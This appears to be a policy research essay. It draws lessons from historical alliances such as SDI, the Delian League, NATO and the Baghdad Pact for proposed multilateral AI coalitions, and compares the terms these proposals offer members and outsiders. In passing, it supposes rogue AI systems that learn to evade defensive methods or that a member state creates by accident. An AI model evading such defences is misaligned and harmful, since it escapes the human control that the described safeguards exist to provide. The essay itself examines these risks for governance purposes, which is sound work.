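In March 1985 the American defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, separately invited allies to join research for the Strategic Defense Initiative and gave them sixty days to reply. Britain signed an agreement that December. West Germany, Israel and Italy followed in 1986, and Japan in 1987. The agreements mainly set the terms on which companies and laboratories in these countries could compete for contracts. Britain had asked for a guarantee of $1.5 billion in work and did not get it. Canada's government declined to take part but let Canadian companies bid.

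France refused too. President François Mitterrand worried that SDI would draw away Europe's best engineers, and that a Soviet shield built in response would make the small French nuclear force useless. In April 1985 his government proposed Eureka, a European civilian research programme, and seventeen countries launched it in July. Britain, West Germany and Italy signed up for both Eureka and SDI, which was an inexpensive way to hedge. Eureka is still running, but the United States ended SDI in 1993 without deploying a shield.

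President Donald Trump revived the idea of a national missile shield in 2025 as the Golden Dome, without offering to share it with Russia or China. Canada, which had refused to join an American missile defence system in 2005, opened talks on joining. Trump said that membership would cost Canada $61 billion, or nothing if it became an American state, and Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, Bob Rae, compared this to a protection racket. China and Russia called the project "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement in May 2025, and China then urged the United States to abandon it. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder at first, saying that the shield was a matter for the United States but might require new arms control talks. Soviet leaders had made much the same complaint about SDI, so Reagan's offer to share that system probably did little to soften their opposition.

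### What the invitations achieved

None of the four invitations persuaded the Soviet Union to join when it mattered, but some changed how it behaved. After Baruch's speech, it had to produce its own plan, and it gradually accepted more inspection and a more even sequence of steps than it had first proposed. These were changes in its public position, and it was building a bomb throughout. The 1947 invitation may have made matters worse, because Stalin's response fell hardest on the countries that had wanted to accept.

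The United States kept control of the timing, the votes or the technology in every one of these offers. That may explain the refusals, but there is no offer without American control to compare them with. A fairer sequence would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan if Gromyko was right about Stalin. In Intelsat, the United States gave up its majority in 1973, and the Soviet Union waited another eighteen years to join. This delay suggests that a lead state cannot count on winning over its rival by giving up some votes a few years late. It does not prove that votes were unimportant, because by 1973 the Soviet Union had a rival organisation to protect.

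How much membership would have exposed at home seems to explain the Soviet responses at least as well. Under the Baruch Plan, foreign inspectors would have entered Soviet mines and laboratories. The Marshall Plan required economic data and would have loosened Moscow's hold on its neighbours. Intelsat required nothing similar, and it is the only one of the four that the Soviet Union used and eventually joined. This is an argument for an AI coalition to start with services that need little access to the rival's systems. For example, the two sides could exchange warnings about engineered pathogens long before either let the other's engineers into its data centres.

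Openness probably helped to attract other countries, though its effect is hard to separate from the appeal of what they were offered. The 16 countries that took part in the Marshall Plan needed the money, and most would have taken it even if Marshall had never mentioned the Soviet Union. Openness made joining easier to defend at home, as it did for Bidault. It also let neutral countries such as Sweden say that they were joining a European programme and that Moscow had chosen to stay away. Reagan's promise to share SDI had no such effect. There was no organisation to carry it out, and the five governments that signed agreements were mostly interested in contracts and in their relations with Washington.

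An open invitation was of little use to states that the rival could punish for accepting it. Yugoslavia turned down Marshall Plan aid in 1947, along with the rest of eastern Europe. Stalin broke with its leader, Tito, the following year, and Yugoslavia soon accepted American aid and later joined Intelsat. Its government was communist throughout, so ideology was not the main obstacle. A coalition that wants to recruit the rival's neighbours would need to consider how to protect them after they sign.

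Four cases with the same rival and the same lead state cannot establish a general rule. The cases are also not independent, because Soviet leaders judged each offer partly by what they had learned from the last. Stalin made the first two decisions himself, and a less suspicious ruler might have decided differently. A rival that traded heavily with the lead state would have more to lose by refusing than the Soviet Union did.

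Gorbachev's objection about milking machines would also apply to an offer to share AI defences. If the United States led an AI coalition and invited China to join, Chinese officials would want to know why a country that would not sell them its most advanced chips was willing to share what it had built with those chips.

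## Past alliances that left the rival out

Most alliances offer the rival nothing, because states join them for protection from that rival. Three alliances that began as voluntary protection turned out very differently. The Delian League of ancient Greece became an Athenian empire, NATO outlasted the Soviet Union and kept gaining members, and the Baghdad Pact of 1955 lost its only Arab member after four years.

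### The Delian League

Sparta led the Greek cities that defeated the Persian invasion of 480–479 BC. Its commander, Pausanias, then treated the allies so harshly that many of them, especially cities that Persia had recently ruled, asked Athens to lead instead. The Spartans let this happen because they were tired of the war and regarded Athens as friendly and capable of running it. Sparta, which later became Athens's rival, stayed out of the new Athenian-led league by choice and at first had no complaint about it.

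The members of the Delian League, founded in 478 BC, agreed to keep fighting Persia together. Some provided warships and others paid money, which they stored on the island of Delos. At its height the League had somewhere between 150 and 330 members.

Naxos tried to leave in about 470 BC, and Athens besieged it and forced it back in. In 465 BC Thasos revolted after a quarrel with Athens over a mine and trading posts on the nearby mainland, a dispute that had nothing to do with Persia. It held out for more than two years. When it surrendered, Athens made it pull down its walls, hand over its fleet and give up the mine.

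In *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the Athenian historian Thucydides puts much of the blame on the allies. Most of them disliked long service away from home and paid money instead of sending ships. Athens spent the money on its own navy, so a city that revolted had neither the resources nor the experience to fight. In another passage, he writes that Athens gradually took its allies' ships away, until only Chios and Lesbos still had fleets. The two accounts are compatible, since many cities gave up their ships for convenience and others, like Thasos, lost them as a punishment.

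A member of an AI coalition could become dependent in the same way. Paying a fee is easier than training engineers, and a government that gets good protection from abroad will be tempted to let its own cyber defence teams shrink. After ten years, it might have nobody who could secure its power grid without the coalition's help. Leaving would then be much more dangerous than at the start, even though no one had forced the government to become dependent.

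Fighting with Persia had largely stopped by the middle of the century, but the payments continued. Athens moved the treasury to its own city in 454 BC. After the city of Chalcis revolted in 446 BC, its people had to swear never to rebel and to denounce anyone who did.

Mytilene, the largest city on Lesbos, revolted against Athens in 428 BC, while it still had a fleet. In the speech Thucydides gives its envoys, they say they had followed Athens willingly while it led fairly, but became afraid when they saw it subduing its allies and losing interest in fighting Persia. Thucydides composed the speech, so the reasoning may be partly his, but it closely matches the earlier prediction that Country A would start to worry about the coalition once rogue agents seemed less dangerous.

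Sparta's attitude had changed much sooner. It secretly promised to help Thasos by invading Athenian territory, but an earthquake in 464 BC and a revolt by the helots, the unfree people who farmed the Spartans' land, kept its army at home. The great war between Sparta and Athens began in 431 BC. Thucydides thought its truest cause was the growth of Athenian power and the fear this created in Sparta. He saw the rest of Greece taking sides, some cities at once and others later.

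This fits Waltz's expectation that states resist concentrated power. But Athens had grown strong partly by taking over its allies' money and ships, so its power and its threatening conduct increased together. We cannot tell from this case whether Sparta would have feared an equally strong Athens that had let Naxos go. Sparta took no tribute from its own allies, but it made sure that friendly oligarchies governed them. Many Greeks still hoped that Sparta would liberate them from Athens, which suggests that a rival does not need a good record to attract a protector's unhappy allies.

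### Why western Europe wanted American protection

NATO also began with requests for help. According to the Hoover Institution, the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in the summer of 1948 first prompted the alliance. Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had already signed a defence treaty in March 1948, partly to show Washington that they would do some of the work themselves. Twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, and the American Senate approved it by 82 votes to 13 (Larres, *North Atlantic Treaty Organization*).

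The Europeans may have overestimated the danger of invasion. In *NATO in the Beholder's Eye*, Mastny (2002) finds no sign that Stalin expected a war with the West in the first years after 1945, and reports that Stalin demobilised more of his army than western governments believed. But Czechoslovakia had lost its independence without an invasion, so its neighbours still had good reason to want a powerful ally.

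Norway, which borders Russia, joined NATO but promised Moscow that it would not allow foreign bases on its territory unless it was attacked or threatened. An AI coalition could make a similar arrangement, for instance by letting a member that borders the rival use the defences without hosting any of the coalition's data centres.

### The Soviet request to join NATO

In 1954 six western European countries were planning a European Defence Community, a joint army that would include West German soldiers. At a conference in Berlin that February, Molotov proposed a fifty-year security treaty for the whole of Europe instead. The United States would have been only an observer, like China, and according to Mastny the western representatives laughed.

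On 31 March the Soviet government tried again, now accepting American participation in the European treaty and saying it was willing to discuss joining NATO. The internal memorandum behind this offer appears in the Wilson Center's *Molotov's Proposal that the USSR Join NATO, March 1954*. Molotov's deputy, Gromyko, had drafted a statement that the Soviet Union would join on certain conditions. Molotov changed it to say that the Soviet Union was ready to discuss the matter, because a refusal could damage Soviet prestige.

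Molotov expected the West to refuse Soviet membership of NATO. He thought a refusal would help him portray NATO as a military bloc directed against other states and would strengthen opponents of the European army. If the West accepted, he thought Soviet membership would "radically change the character of the pact", and he intended to raise the question of American bases in Europe. Britain, France and the United States refused in May, on the grounds that Soviet membership would be incompatible with NATO's democratic and defensive aims.

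Historians disagree about how serious the offer was. Geoffrey Roberts, who translated the memorandum, believes Molotov thought success unlikely but did not rule out joining NATO. He points out that Soviet diplomats could want both propaganda and an agreement. Mastny calls the proposal "bizarre". He quotes an American adviser who was surprised that Molotov had not made a simpler offer in Berlin, to tolerate NATO if the West gave up the European army. The adviser thought this offer would have ended the plan for the army.

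The memorandum fits both views, because Molotov stood to gain from either answer. The western governments could have learned more by naming their conditions and seeing how he reacted, but talks would have put the European army at risk. A lead state would face much the same problem if the rival power applied to join an AI coalition. If it had already published its entry conditions, it could ask the rival to meet them without either admitting it or turning it away.

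### West Germany and the Warsaw Pact

The French parliament rejected the European army in August 1954, but this did not stop West German rearmament. Within two months the western governments agreed to admit West Germany to NATO, and it joined in May 1955. On 14 May the Soviet Union, Albania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Romania signed a defence treaty in Warsaw.

The *Warsaw Pact Treaty* (1955), held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, supports the view that the pact was a reaction to NATO. Its preamble describes West German rearmament as a threat to peaceful states. Any country could apply to join, whatever its political system, and the treaty would lapse if Europe agreed on a general security treaty. The timing fits too, because Soviet officials wrote the first drafts at the end of 1954, soon after the western agreement on West Germany.

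Other evidence suggests that the pact mainly formalised control that Moscow already had. The Soviet Union had troops in several of these countries and separate military treaties with most of them. In Warsaw the delegates adopted the Soviet text without real discussion, and Marshal Zhukov announced how many troops each country would contribute. Soviet officials later cut a Polish colonel's record of that meeting to a single page. The pact also helped Moscow justify keeping troops in Hungary and Romania. Its legal right to do so had rested on the need to supply its forces in Austria, which it was about to withdraw.

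Mastny argues instead that Khrushchev wanted the Warsaw Pact as something to trade. Mastny adopts a western description of the early pact as a "cardboard castle". Khrushchev could offer to dissolve it if the West dissolved NATO. The Soviet Union would still have had its separate treaties with eastern Europe, and would have been the strongest state in whatever security system came next.

The western decision on West Germany best explains why the pact appeared in 1955, and existing Soviet control explains why these countries signed it. Their own wishes had a little influence. East Germany wanted a small alliance with Poland and Czechoslovakia, while Poland preferred a larger one, in which its army would rank second only to the Soviet army and the new East German forces would be under tighter control. Moscow chose the larger version. But we should not count seven eastern European governments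 as having freely balanced against NATO. If a rival AI power announced a counter-coalition, it would be worth asking how many of its members could have refused to join.

The treatment of members that wanted to leave is better evidence of the difference between the alliances. Hungary announced its withdrawal from the Warsaw Pact in November 1956, and Soviet troops crushed its government within days. France left NATO's military command in 1966 and told American troops to leave, which they did. Albania left the Warsaw Pact in 1968, but it had no land border with any other member and no longer had Soviet forces on its territory.

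NATO's survival after 1991 is harder to explain, since the threat it was formed to counter was gone. McCallion notes that alliances formed between 1815 and 1944 lasted less than ten years on average, while American alliances since the Second World War have averaged more than forty. He considers this longevity a problem because an alliance can become an end in itself. NATO's eastern European members would reply that they joined after 1991 because they expected Russia to become dangerous again.

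### Finland and Sweden

Finland and Sweden stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War. They worked closely with it from the 1990s but did not apply to join, even after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In December 2021 Russia demanded a guarantee that NATO would admit no new members. Russia invaded Ukraine two months later, and in May 2022 both countries applied. Only a minority of Finns had supported joining for decades, but support rose to about three-quarters of the public.

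Finland joined NATO in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024. Russia's invasion of Ukraine can explain Sweden's decision, since NATO's offer had changed very little while the danger from Russia suddenly looked much greater. The National Museum of American Diplomacy's *The Need for a Transatlantic Partnership* connects Sweden's accession to a friendship with the United States that began with a treaty in 1783, but that friendship can hardly explain the decision because it had lasted more than two centuries without an alliance.

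In 1947, with no ally to defend it, Finland gave way to Moscow over the Marshall Plan. In 2022 it applied to join NATO. Finland has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, and its different choices show that we cannot predict from closeness to a dangerous neighbour alone whether a state will resist or give way. By 2022 it had a large trained reserve, most of the Russian army was busy in Ukraine, and Britain and the United States offered support while the application was pending. The decision to apply also fits Walt's condition that states are more likely to balance when they have credible allies.

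A rival that attacks its neighbours may do more to bring states into the coalition than any new service would, which could give a lead state some reassurance. But the coalition cannot count on such an attack, and existing members can delay the entry of new ones. Turkey delayed Sweden's entry into NATO for more than a year, mainly over Sweden's treatment of Kurdish groups that Turkey regards as terrorists, and Hungary delayed it further.

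### The Baghdad Pact

In the early 1950s the United States and Britain wanted an alliance to keep the Soviet Union out of the Middle East. Egypt refused to join the first version, so the United States turned to the countries nearer the Soviet border. Turkey and Iraq signed the Baghdad Pact on 24 February 1955, and Britain, Pakistan and Iran joined later that year.

The treaty was open to every member of the Arab League, including Egypt. Other states concerned with the region's security could join if Turkey and Iraq both recognised them, which excluded Israel because Iraq did not recognise it. Members promised to cooperate in defence but left the details to later agreements. Iraq used the pact to replace an unpopular 1930 treaty with Britain. It regained control of two air bases, though British aircraft could still use them.

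Ara Sanjian describes the negotiations in his doctoral thesis, *Turkey and Her Arab Neighbours 1954-1958*. The British and their Arab partners wanted the pact for different reasons. A Foreign Office telegram said its main value was that it "turns Arab eyes away from Palestine towards the outside danger". Iraq's prime minister, Nuri al-Said, knew that Arab voters cared far more about Israel than about the Soviet Union, so he insisted on an exchange of letters in which Turkey promised to help carry out the United Nations resolutions on Palestine.

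Nuri also distrusted Turkey, whose Ottoman predecessors had ruled Iraq until the First World War, and he rejected any wording that might let Turkish troops enter his country. Turkish officers had just proposed, in secret talks in London, to send troops into northern Iraq if a general war with the Soviet bloc was coming. The Foreign Office knew about the plan but did not tell even its own embassies in Ankara and Baghdad, and the British let Nuri sign without knowing that his suspicion was correct. Members of an AI coalition may likewise worry about the lead state's emergency plans for their networks, which the treaty may not mention.

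### Egypt's response

Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, did not think the Soviet Union was the main danger. British troops had been in Egypt since 1882, and the last of them were not due to leave the Suez Canal until 1956. According to his confidant Mohamed Heikal, Nasser asked the American secretary of state how he could tell his people to ignore an armed man sixty miles away and worry about another who was thousands of miles away.

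He also thought the pact would make Iraq the leading Arab state in Egypt's place. He had some reason to, since the UK Defence Journal notes that Iraq's government saw the pact as a way to strengthen its position against him. Saudi Arabia took Egypt's side in January 1955, before the treaty was complete. The Saudi royal family had driven the Hashemites, the dynasty that ruled Iraq and Jordan, out of western Arabia thirty years earlier.

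Nasser campaigned against the Baghdad Pact on the radio. In September 1955 he announced a large purchase of Soviet weapons through Czechoslovakia, and in October he signed defence agreements with Syria and Saudi Arabia. The pact was only one reason for the arms purchase. Israeli troops had raided Gaza four days after Turkey and Iraq signed the pact, killing more than thirty Egyptian soldiers, and western governments would not sell Egypt the arms it wanted. The purchase still gave the Soviet Union an important partner on the far side of the alliance meant to contain it.

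Sanjian argues that American hesitation encouraged Egypt and Syria to resist. The United States had promoted the alliance but never became a full member. He also blames Turkish leaders, who tried to recruit Arab governments in a high-handed way and ignored advice from their own diplomats.

### Jordan's refusal and Iraq's exit

Jordan stayed out of the Baghdad Pact despite its close ties to two members, Britain and Iraq. Britain paid for Jordan's army, a British general commanded it, and King Hussein was related to the king of Iraq. In December 1955 Britain sent General Gerald Templer to Amman to offer more troops and equipment if Jordan joined. Riots broke out, two governments fell in quick succession, and the king gave up the idea. The State Department's history, *The Baghdad Pact (1955) and the Central Treaty Organization (CENTO)*, attributes the outcome to domestic opposition. Many of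 Jordan's people were Palestinians, who saw Israel as their main enemy.

Three months later Hussein dismissed his British general. Egypt, Syria and Saudi Arabia then promised to replace the British subsidy, but only the Saudis paid anything. An uncommitted state that rejects an AI coalition because the rival power has promised it equivalent services could likewise receive little or none of what it was promised.

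Nuri had avoided Jordan's problem by keeping the decision away from the public. A parliament whose members he had largely chosen approved the pact by 112 votes to 4. In 1956 Britain joined France and Israel in attacking Egypt, which made an alliance with Britain much harder for any Arab government to defend. In July 1958 Iraqi officers overthrew the monarchy and killed the king and Nuri. The pact was one cause of the revolution among others. Iraq's membership had depended on a few unpopular men staying in power, and the new government left the pact in March 1959.

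The remaining members renamed the alliance the Central Treaty Organization and kept it going for another twenty years, though it never had a permanent military command. Pakistan had hoped for help against India, but the other members replied that the alliance existed to counter the Soviet Union. Iran and Pakistan left in 1979, and the alliance dissolved.

### What separated attraction from opposition

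A shared view of the threat explains much of the Baghdad Pact's record. Turkey and Iran both bordered the Soviet Union and had faced Soviet pressure in the 1940s, so they joined and stayed. Egypt and Jordan were worried about Britain and Israel and did not join. This fits Walt's theory, but the pact is among the Middle Eastern alliances he coded, so it is not independent evidence. The Delian League counts against the theory. Most members stayed for decades after the Persian danger had faded because they had lost the means to leave. A common enemy therefore explains why states join an alliance better than it explains why they stay.

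The protector's distance also mattered. The United States was an ocean away from western Europe and the Soviet army was in Germany, which made it easier for Europeans to believe that the Americans were the safer of the two. Britain was also far from Egypt, but Nasser feared it because its soldiers were at the Suez Canal. The sea did not protect Naxos from Athens either, since the Athenian navy could reach any island. In these cases, as with AI, the protector's access to a country mattered more than its distance.

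The Delian League is also the best evidence that members should keep their own forces. NATO's larger members did, and France could leave the military command without fearing that its allies would attack. But Mytilene had a fleet and still lost when it revolted against Athens. Iceland, a NATO member since 1949, has never had an army, yet it got most of what it wanted in a fishing dispute with Britain in the 1970s after threatening to close an important American-run base. It could bargain because its allies needed its location and the United States did not want to coerce it. A small member of an AI coalition might get similar protection from hosting something the others could not easily replace, such as a data centre or a factory for an essential part.

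Local rivalries did the most damage to the Baghdad Pact. Its sponsors treated the contest between Egypt and Iraq as a distraction from the Soviet threat, but for both governments it was at least as important. Greece and Turkey, by contrast, joined NATO together in 1952 and stayed in the alliance despite their rivalry. They came close to war over Cyprus in 1974, and Greece left the military command for six years, but both still wanted protection from the Soviet Union and each had a reason to stay while its rival was a member. Egypt could have joined the Baghdad Pact too, but only after Iraq had helped write the terms. An AI coalition that wants two hostile neighbours as members should probably negotiate with both before either signs.

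## How proposed multilateral AI projects would treat members and outsiders

In researchers' published plans for multilateral AI projects, a few states would set up the project before inviting the rest. Most countries could therefore join only on other states' terms, as Egypt could with the Baghdad Pact. The plans differ a good deal in what they offer other states, and even more in what would happen to a state that refused.

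### Six plans

The proposal closest to shared AI defence comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. His *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) argues that regulation will not reliably prevent rogue AI, so humanity also needs defensive AI that is more capable than the rogue systems. Independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies would develop it, mostly with government money. They would share results with one another but keep them secret from everyone else, and their rules would forbid using AI to gain military or economic dominance. Bengio has since argued for managing AI as a global public good, in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), and co-written the memo *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025).

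*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the American government, its democratic allies and Western AI companies. The partners would pay for enormous data centres and train frontier models, the largest and most capable of their time. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries got different levels of access depending on what they paid.

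In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sets out a plan for nine founding countries to develop AGI together, and eventually superintelligence. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the American-led satellite organisation. MacAskill presents the note as unfinished, and he has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing it.

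In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose that states stop the most advanced AI training instead of sharing it. They fear that superintelligence built with today's methods would lead to human extinction. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that every other state could join.

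*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that a few European states found an organisation to control most advanced computing power, with membership open to everyone. They would press the United States and China to join by warning that they might act against dangerous AI projects outside it.

Under Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model, development is left to one or more companies, probably American, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them.

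None of these plans explicitly aims to give democracies a lasting lead, unlike the "entente" strategy that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out in 2024.

| Plan | Who may join | What members receive | What they give up | Who decides | What the author expects of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's network | Democracies | Defensive AI and shared research | Money, and any use of the laboratories for dominance | Independent laboratories under a multilateral body | Some will regulate AI badly or not at all |
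| Belfield's partnership | American allies and companies | Access to frontier models | Money, chips, talent and energy | The United States, after consulting the others | The rival may feel threatened, but inspections could reassure it |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then any state or very large company | Profits and advanced chips, plus votes for states | Independent frontier training | The United States has 52% of votes; major decisions need two-thirds | They stop frontier training, or lose AI-related trade |
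| MIRI's agreement | Every state | Security and access to permitted AI | Large-scale training and some research | The United States and China | Nearly all join, some under pressure |
| European-led coalition | Any willing state | AI services and a quota of computing power | Control of most advanced computing | A strong executive, which a minority of members can check | Warnings help to bring them in |
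| Open global investment | Any investor | Profits and shareholder votes | The price of the shares | Shareholders and the host government | Rivals keep their own projects, perhaps with less urgency |

### What uncommitted states would gain

Under MacAskill's plan, the country of twenty million in the earlier examples could do quite well without joining. A non-member is "in good standing" if it commits no aggression against members and doesn't use more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (single calculations) to train a model without permission. The country could not afford to train such a model anyway. If it stayed in good standing, it could buy access to some of the project's AI, trade in AI products and own part of the project.

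MacAskill proposes reserving a tenth of the project's equity for countries in good standing, with half of that divided equally and half by population. If all 195 or so countries qualified, a country of about 20 million people would own about 0.04% of the project. On profits of $1 trillion a year, it would get roughly $380 million, or $19 per inhabitant.

Members also get votes, a return on their investment and the right to buy advanced chips. A country with its own AI industry would value the chips highly, but many others would probably free-ride by staying out and taking the money, as in case 2 of the worked example. MacAskill is happy with this, because a country that benefits from the project has less reason to steal its models or cut corners on safety.

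Scher and colleagues ask much more of small countries. They would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities and ordinary companies in countries that never planned to build superintelligence.

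A government that fears superintelligence would have good reason to accept these terms, like Country A in the earlier example. A government without that fear would be closer to Country B, and it could not turn to the rival power for help because the rival would be running the coalition.

Bengio and Belfield offer membership to fewer states. A democracy with good researchers but no leading AI company would gain the most from Bengio's network, since it would get protection and perhaps a laboratory of its own. Bengio suggested to an American advisory committee that poorer countries might sign a treaty on AI regulation and monitoring if they shared in the benefits of AI. Belfield says more research is needed on what poorer countries could bargain for. He also admits that a related agreement on chips could annoy the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Schweller would expect such states to consider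 the rival's offer.

Populous countries such as India, Indonesia and Nigeria might prefer the European-led coalition, because its quotas of computing power would partly reflect population and need. Bostrom's model would suit countries with large savings, such as Norway. He concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, though he thinks they would have even less under most realistic alternatives. A state that buys shares gives up almost no autonomy, but the shares do nothing to protect its hospitals or power grid.

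Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea appear as likely members in several of these plans. Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends that the European Union form a partnership with them and India outside the "US-China binary". Having several possible partners should help these countries bargain. MacAskill suggests that democracies other than the United States form their own coalition before negotiating with Washington. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, supply China instead or build a competing project. In effect, they would threaten to balance against the United States to get better terms for joining it. He thinks the threats may not need to be very credible, because the allies would be asking for so little.

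### Whether allies restrain the lead state

A rival might fear that one national leader would secretly decide to use advanced AI against it in a surprise attack. Belfield thinks including allies in a joint project would reduce this fear, because it would be hard to persuade allies and companies in secret to support such a plan. The partners would also have to tell one another when a large training run was due to start and how much computing power it would use, and they could pass some of this information on to the rival.

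The argument works if the allies have to approve the attack. Suppose eight allied governments must agree, and each has a 20% chance of refusing or leaking the plan. The chance that all eight agree and keep the plan secret is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. But if the lead state needs nobody's approval, the number of allies makes no difference.

Under Belfield's terms, the United States probably would not need its partners' approval. He expects it to make the final decisions and to notify or consult them, because voting could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. The data centres would be on American soil, and American security agencies would guard them. Once the allies had agreed to help build a powerful model, a later American president could use it without asking them again.

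Belfield relies instead on the allies' power to leave. The threat of leaving should restrain the United States while it still needs their money and equipment, but an ally that left later would lose access to the finished model while the United States kept it. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have leverage for longer, because the partnership would keep needing Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. Allied membership could therefore somewhat reassure a rival during construction, but much less once the models were built.

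The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. Britain had a formal say in its use, although Belfield describes the project as one that gave allies no part in decisions. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither Britain nor the United States could use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945, and the arrangement gave Japan no warning. In 1946, Congress cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain, even though British scientists had helped to build the bomb.

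Allies can also plan a surprise together. In October 1956, Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed to attack Egypt and hid the plan from the United States.

British participation did make the bomb less of a surprise to the Soviet Union, but only because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the American project with the British team, passed its secrets to Moscow. Belfield proposes very strict security to prevent similar espionage. If it worked, it would also stop leaks that might have reassured the rival, which would then have to rely on whatever inspections and test results the partners agreed to share.

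Secrecy is a bigger problem for Bengio's proposal, which would hide the defensive methods so that a rogue AI cannot learn to evade them. A rival excluded for not being a democracy would know only that several democracies were secretly building AI more capable than anything published, and that the laboratories were working closely with their national-security agencies. The rule against seeking dominance would reassure the rival only if it could check that the laboratories obeyed the rule. The secrecy would also make the rival more suspicious because, as Jervis points out, weapons that depend on surprise are usually offensive.

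MacAskill's plan gives allies stronger powers. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block a major decision.

The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement, which could let the United States make major decisions alone. The eight other founders would hold 15% of the equity, and non-founding countries and companies could buy another 23% in stages, though companies would get no votes. If only shares held by member countries counted, the United States would start with 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, which is more than the two-thirds needed for major decisions. It would fall below two-thirds only after non-founding countries had bought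 more than 11 of the 23 percentage points on sale. MacAskill probably does not intend to give it this much control, since his summary gives the United States 52% of the votes, but a treaty would have to settle which shares count.

Leaders of all the founding countries would also have switches that could disable the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted models, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt one. If these safeguards worked, they would restrain the United States even if it ignored a vote. MacAskill concedes that the United States might reject the switches. As a milder alternative, he suggests that each founder own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

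An ally would also have to be willing to use its switch. Belfield notes that East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence against China. South Korea, which US troops help to defend, would probably hesitate to disable the United States' most valuable project.

Bengio hopes that the members would restrain one another. If one democracy became authoritarian or accidentally created a rogue AI, the others could resist it with AI of comparable power. This is balancing inside the coalition, and it would not require anyone's permission. But Belfield estimates that a frontier data centre for 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so four comparable ones could easily cost more than a trillion. Bengio suggests that the laboratories might pool some of their computing power. This would save money, but a laboratory that depended on another country's data centre would be poorly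 placed to resist that country.

### A monopoly with open membership

MacAskill wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly on developing AGI, because a developer with no close competitors can pause without being overtaken. Members could train models above the 10²⁷ limit only if the project approved and could check that the models would not substantially automate AI research. Countries that did not accept the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

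China could join under these rules. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this more likely. Excluding a willing applicant would also be a major decision, so the United States could not keep China out with its 52% of the votes alone.

MacAskill acknowledges that the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". He argues that the likely alternative is also American domination, by the government or by private companies, with other countries having even less say. This is a strong argument to an American ally with no hope of building AGI itself, but a much weaker one to China, because it assumes that China would otherwise lose the race.

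China would also get a poor deal as a member. Even if it bought all the shares on sale, it would have 23% of the votes, too few to block a major decision alone. The founders would own the switches and the pieces of the encrypted models, so China would lack the protections that MacAskill thinks America's allies need. It would have to stop its own frontier training while the project carried out training runs three or even ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If the United States then took over the project, China would be far behind.

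The Baruch Plan is a closer precedent than the original Intelsat, which the Soviet Union could refuse to join while keeping its own satellites. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. China would likewise have to stop first and trust the project to treat it fairly later.

The larger training runs add to the problem. MacAskill wants a decisive lead so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments, but under Powell's model the lead itself might be threatening enough to provoke sabotage. If sabotage would destroy 5% of what the two sides are disputing, outsiders would have reason to attempt it to prevent a rise of just over 5 percentage points in the project's chance of winning. The true threshold is probably higher, since sabotage usually only delays such a rise, but it could still be low enough to make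 sabotage tempting.

A monopoly would look less like domination if the rival received the same switches as the founders before it had to stop training. MacAskill leaves China out of the proposed founders because he presumes that the United States would refuse to include it, and Washington would probably dislike giving China a switch just as much. Open membership can make a monopoly fairer to allies and small states, but under the terms MacAskill describes, the rival would very likely still see it as American control.

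Under Belfield's proposal, chipmakers would sell their best chips first to the partnership, and perhaps eventually only to it. This could have much the same effect as a legal ban on independent training, which he would avoid. He thinks admitting China would carry too great a risk of espionage. He accepts that China could feel threatened, but says the partnership could become the main place for arms-control inspections. Investment would also grow in steps, which would make it harder for a member to hide a project of similar size. These measures could assure China that there was no secret project, but they would not reduce the American lead that China could already see.

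Bostrom's model can also produce a monopoly. In one version, governments help a single company get ahead, partly by restricting its competitors' access to chips. Rival states could buy perhaps 20% of the company, but some shares would carry far more votes than others. Suppose the company issued 900 shares with one vote each, 90 with ten votes and 10 with a thousand votes, all with equal rights to profits. A rival that owned 200 of the one-vote shares would receive 20% of the profits but only 1.7% of the votes.

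Other states could also lose their shares in a crisis. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Bostrom wants the host government to rule out expropriation through laws and treaties, and wants the company to spread its data centres across several countries. These measures would help, but a government that expected a war might still break its promise.

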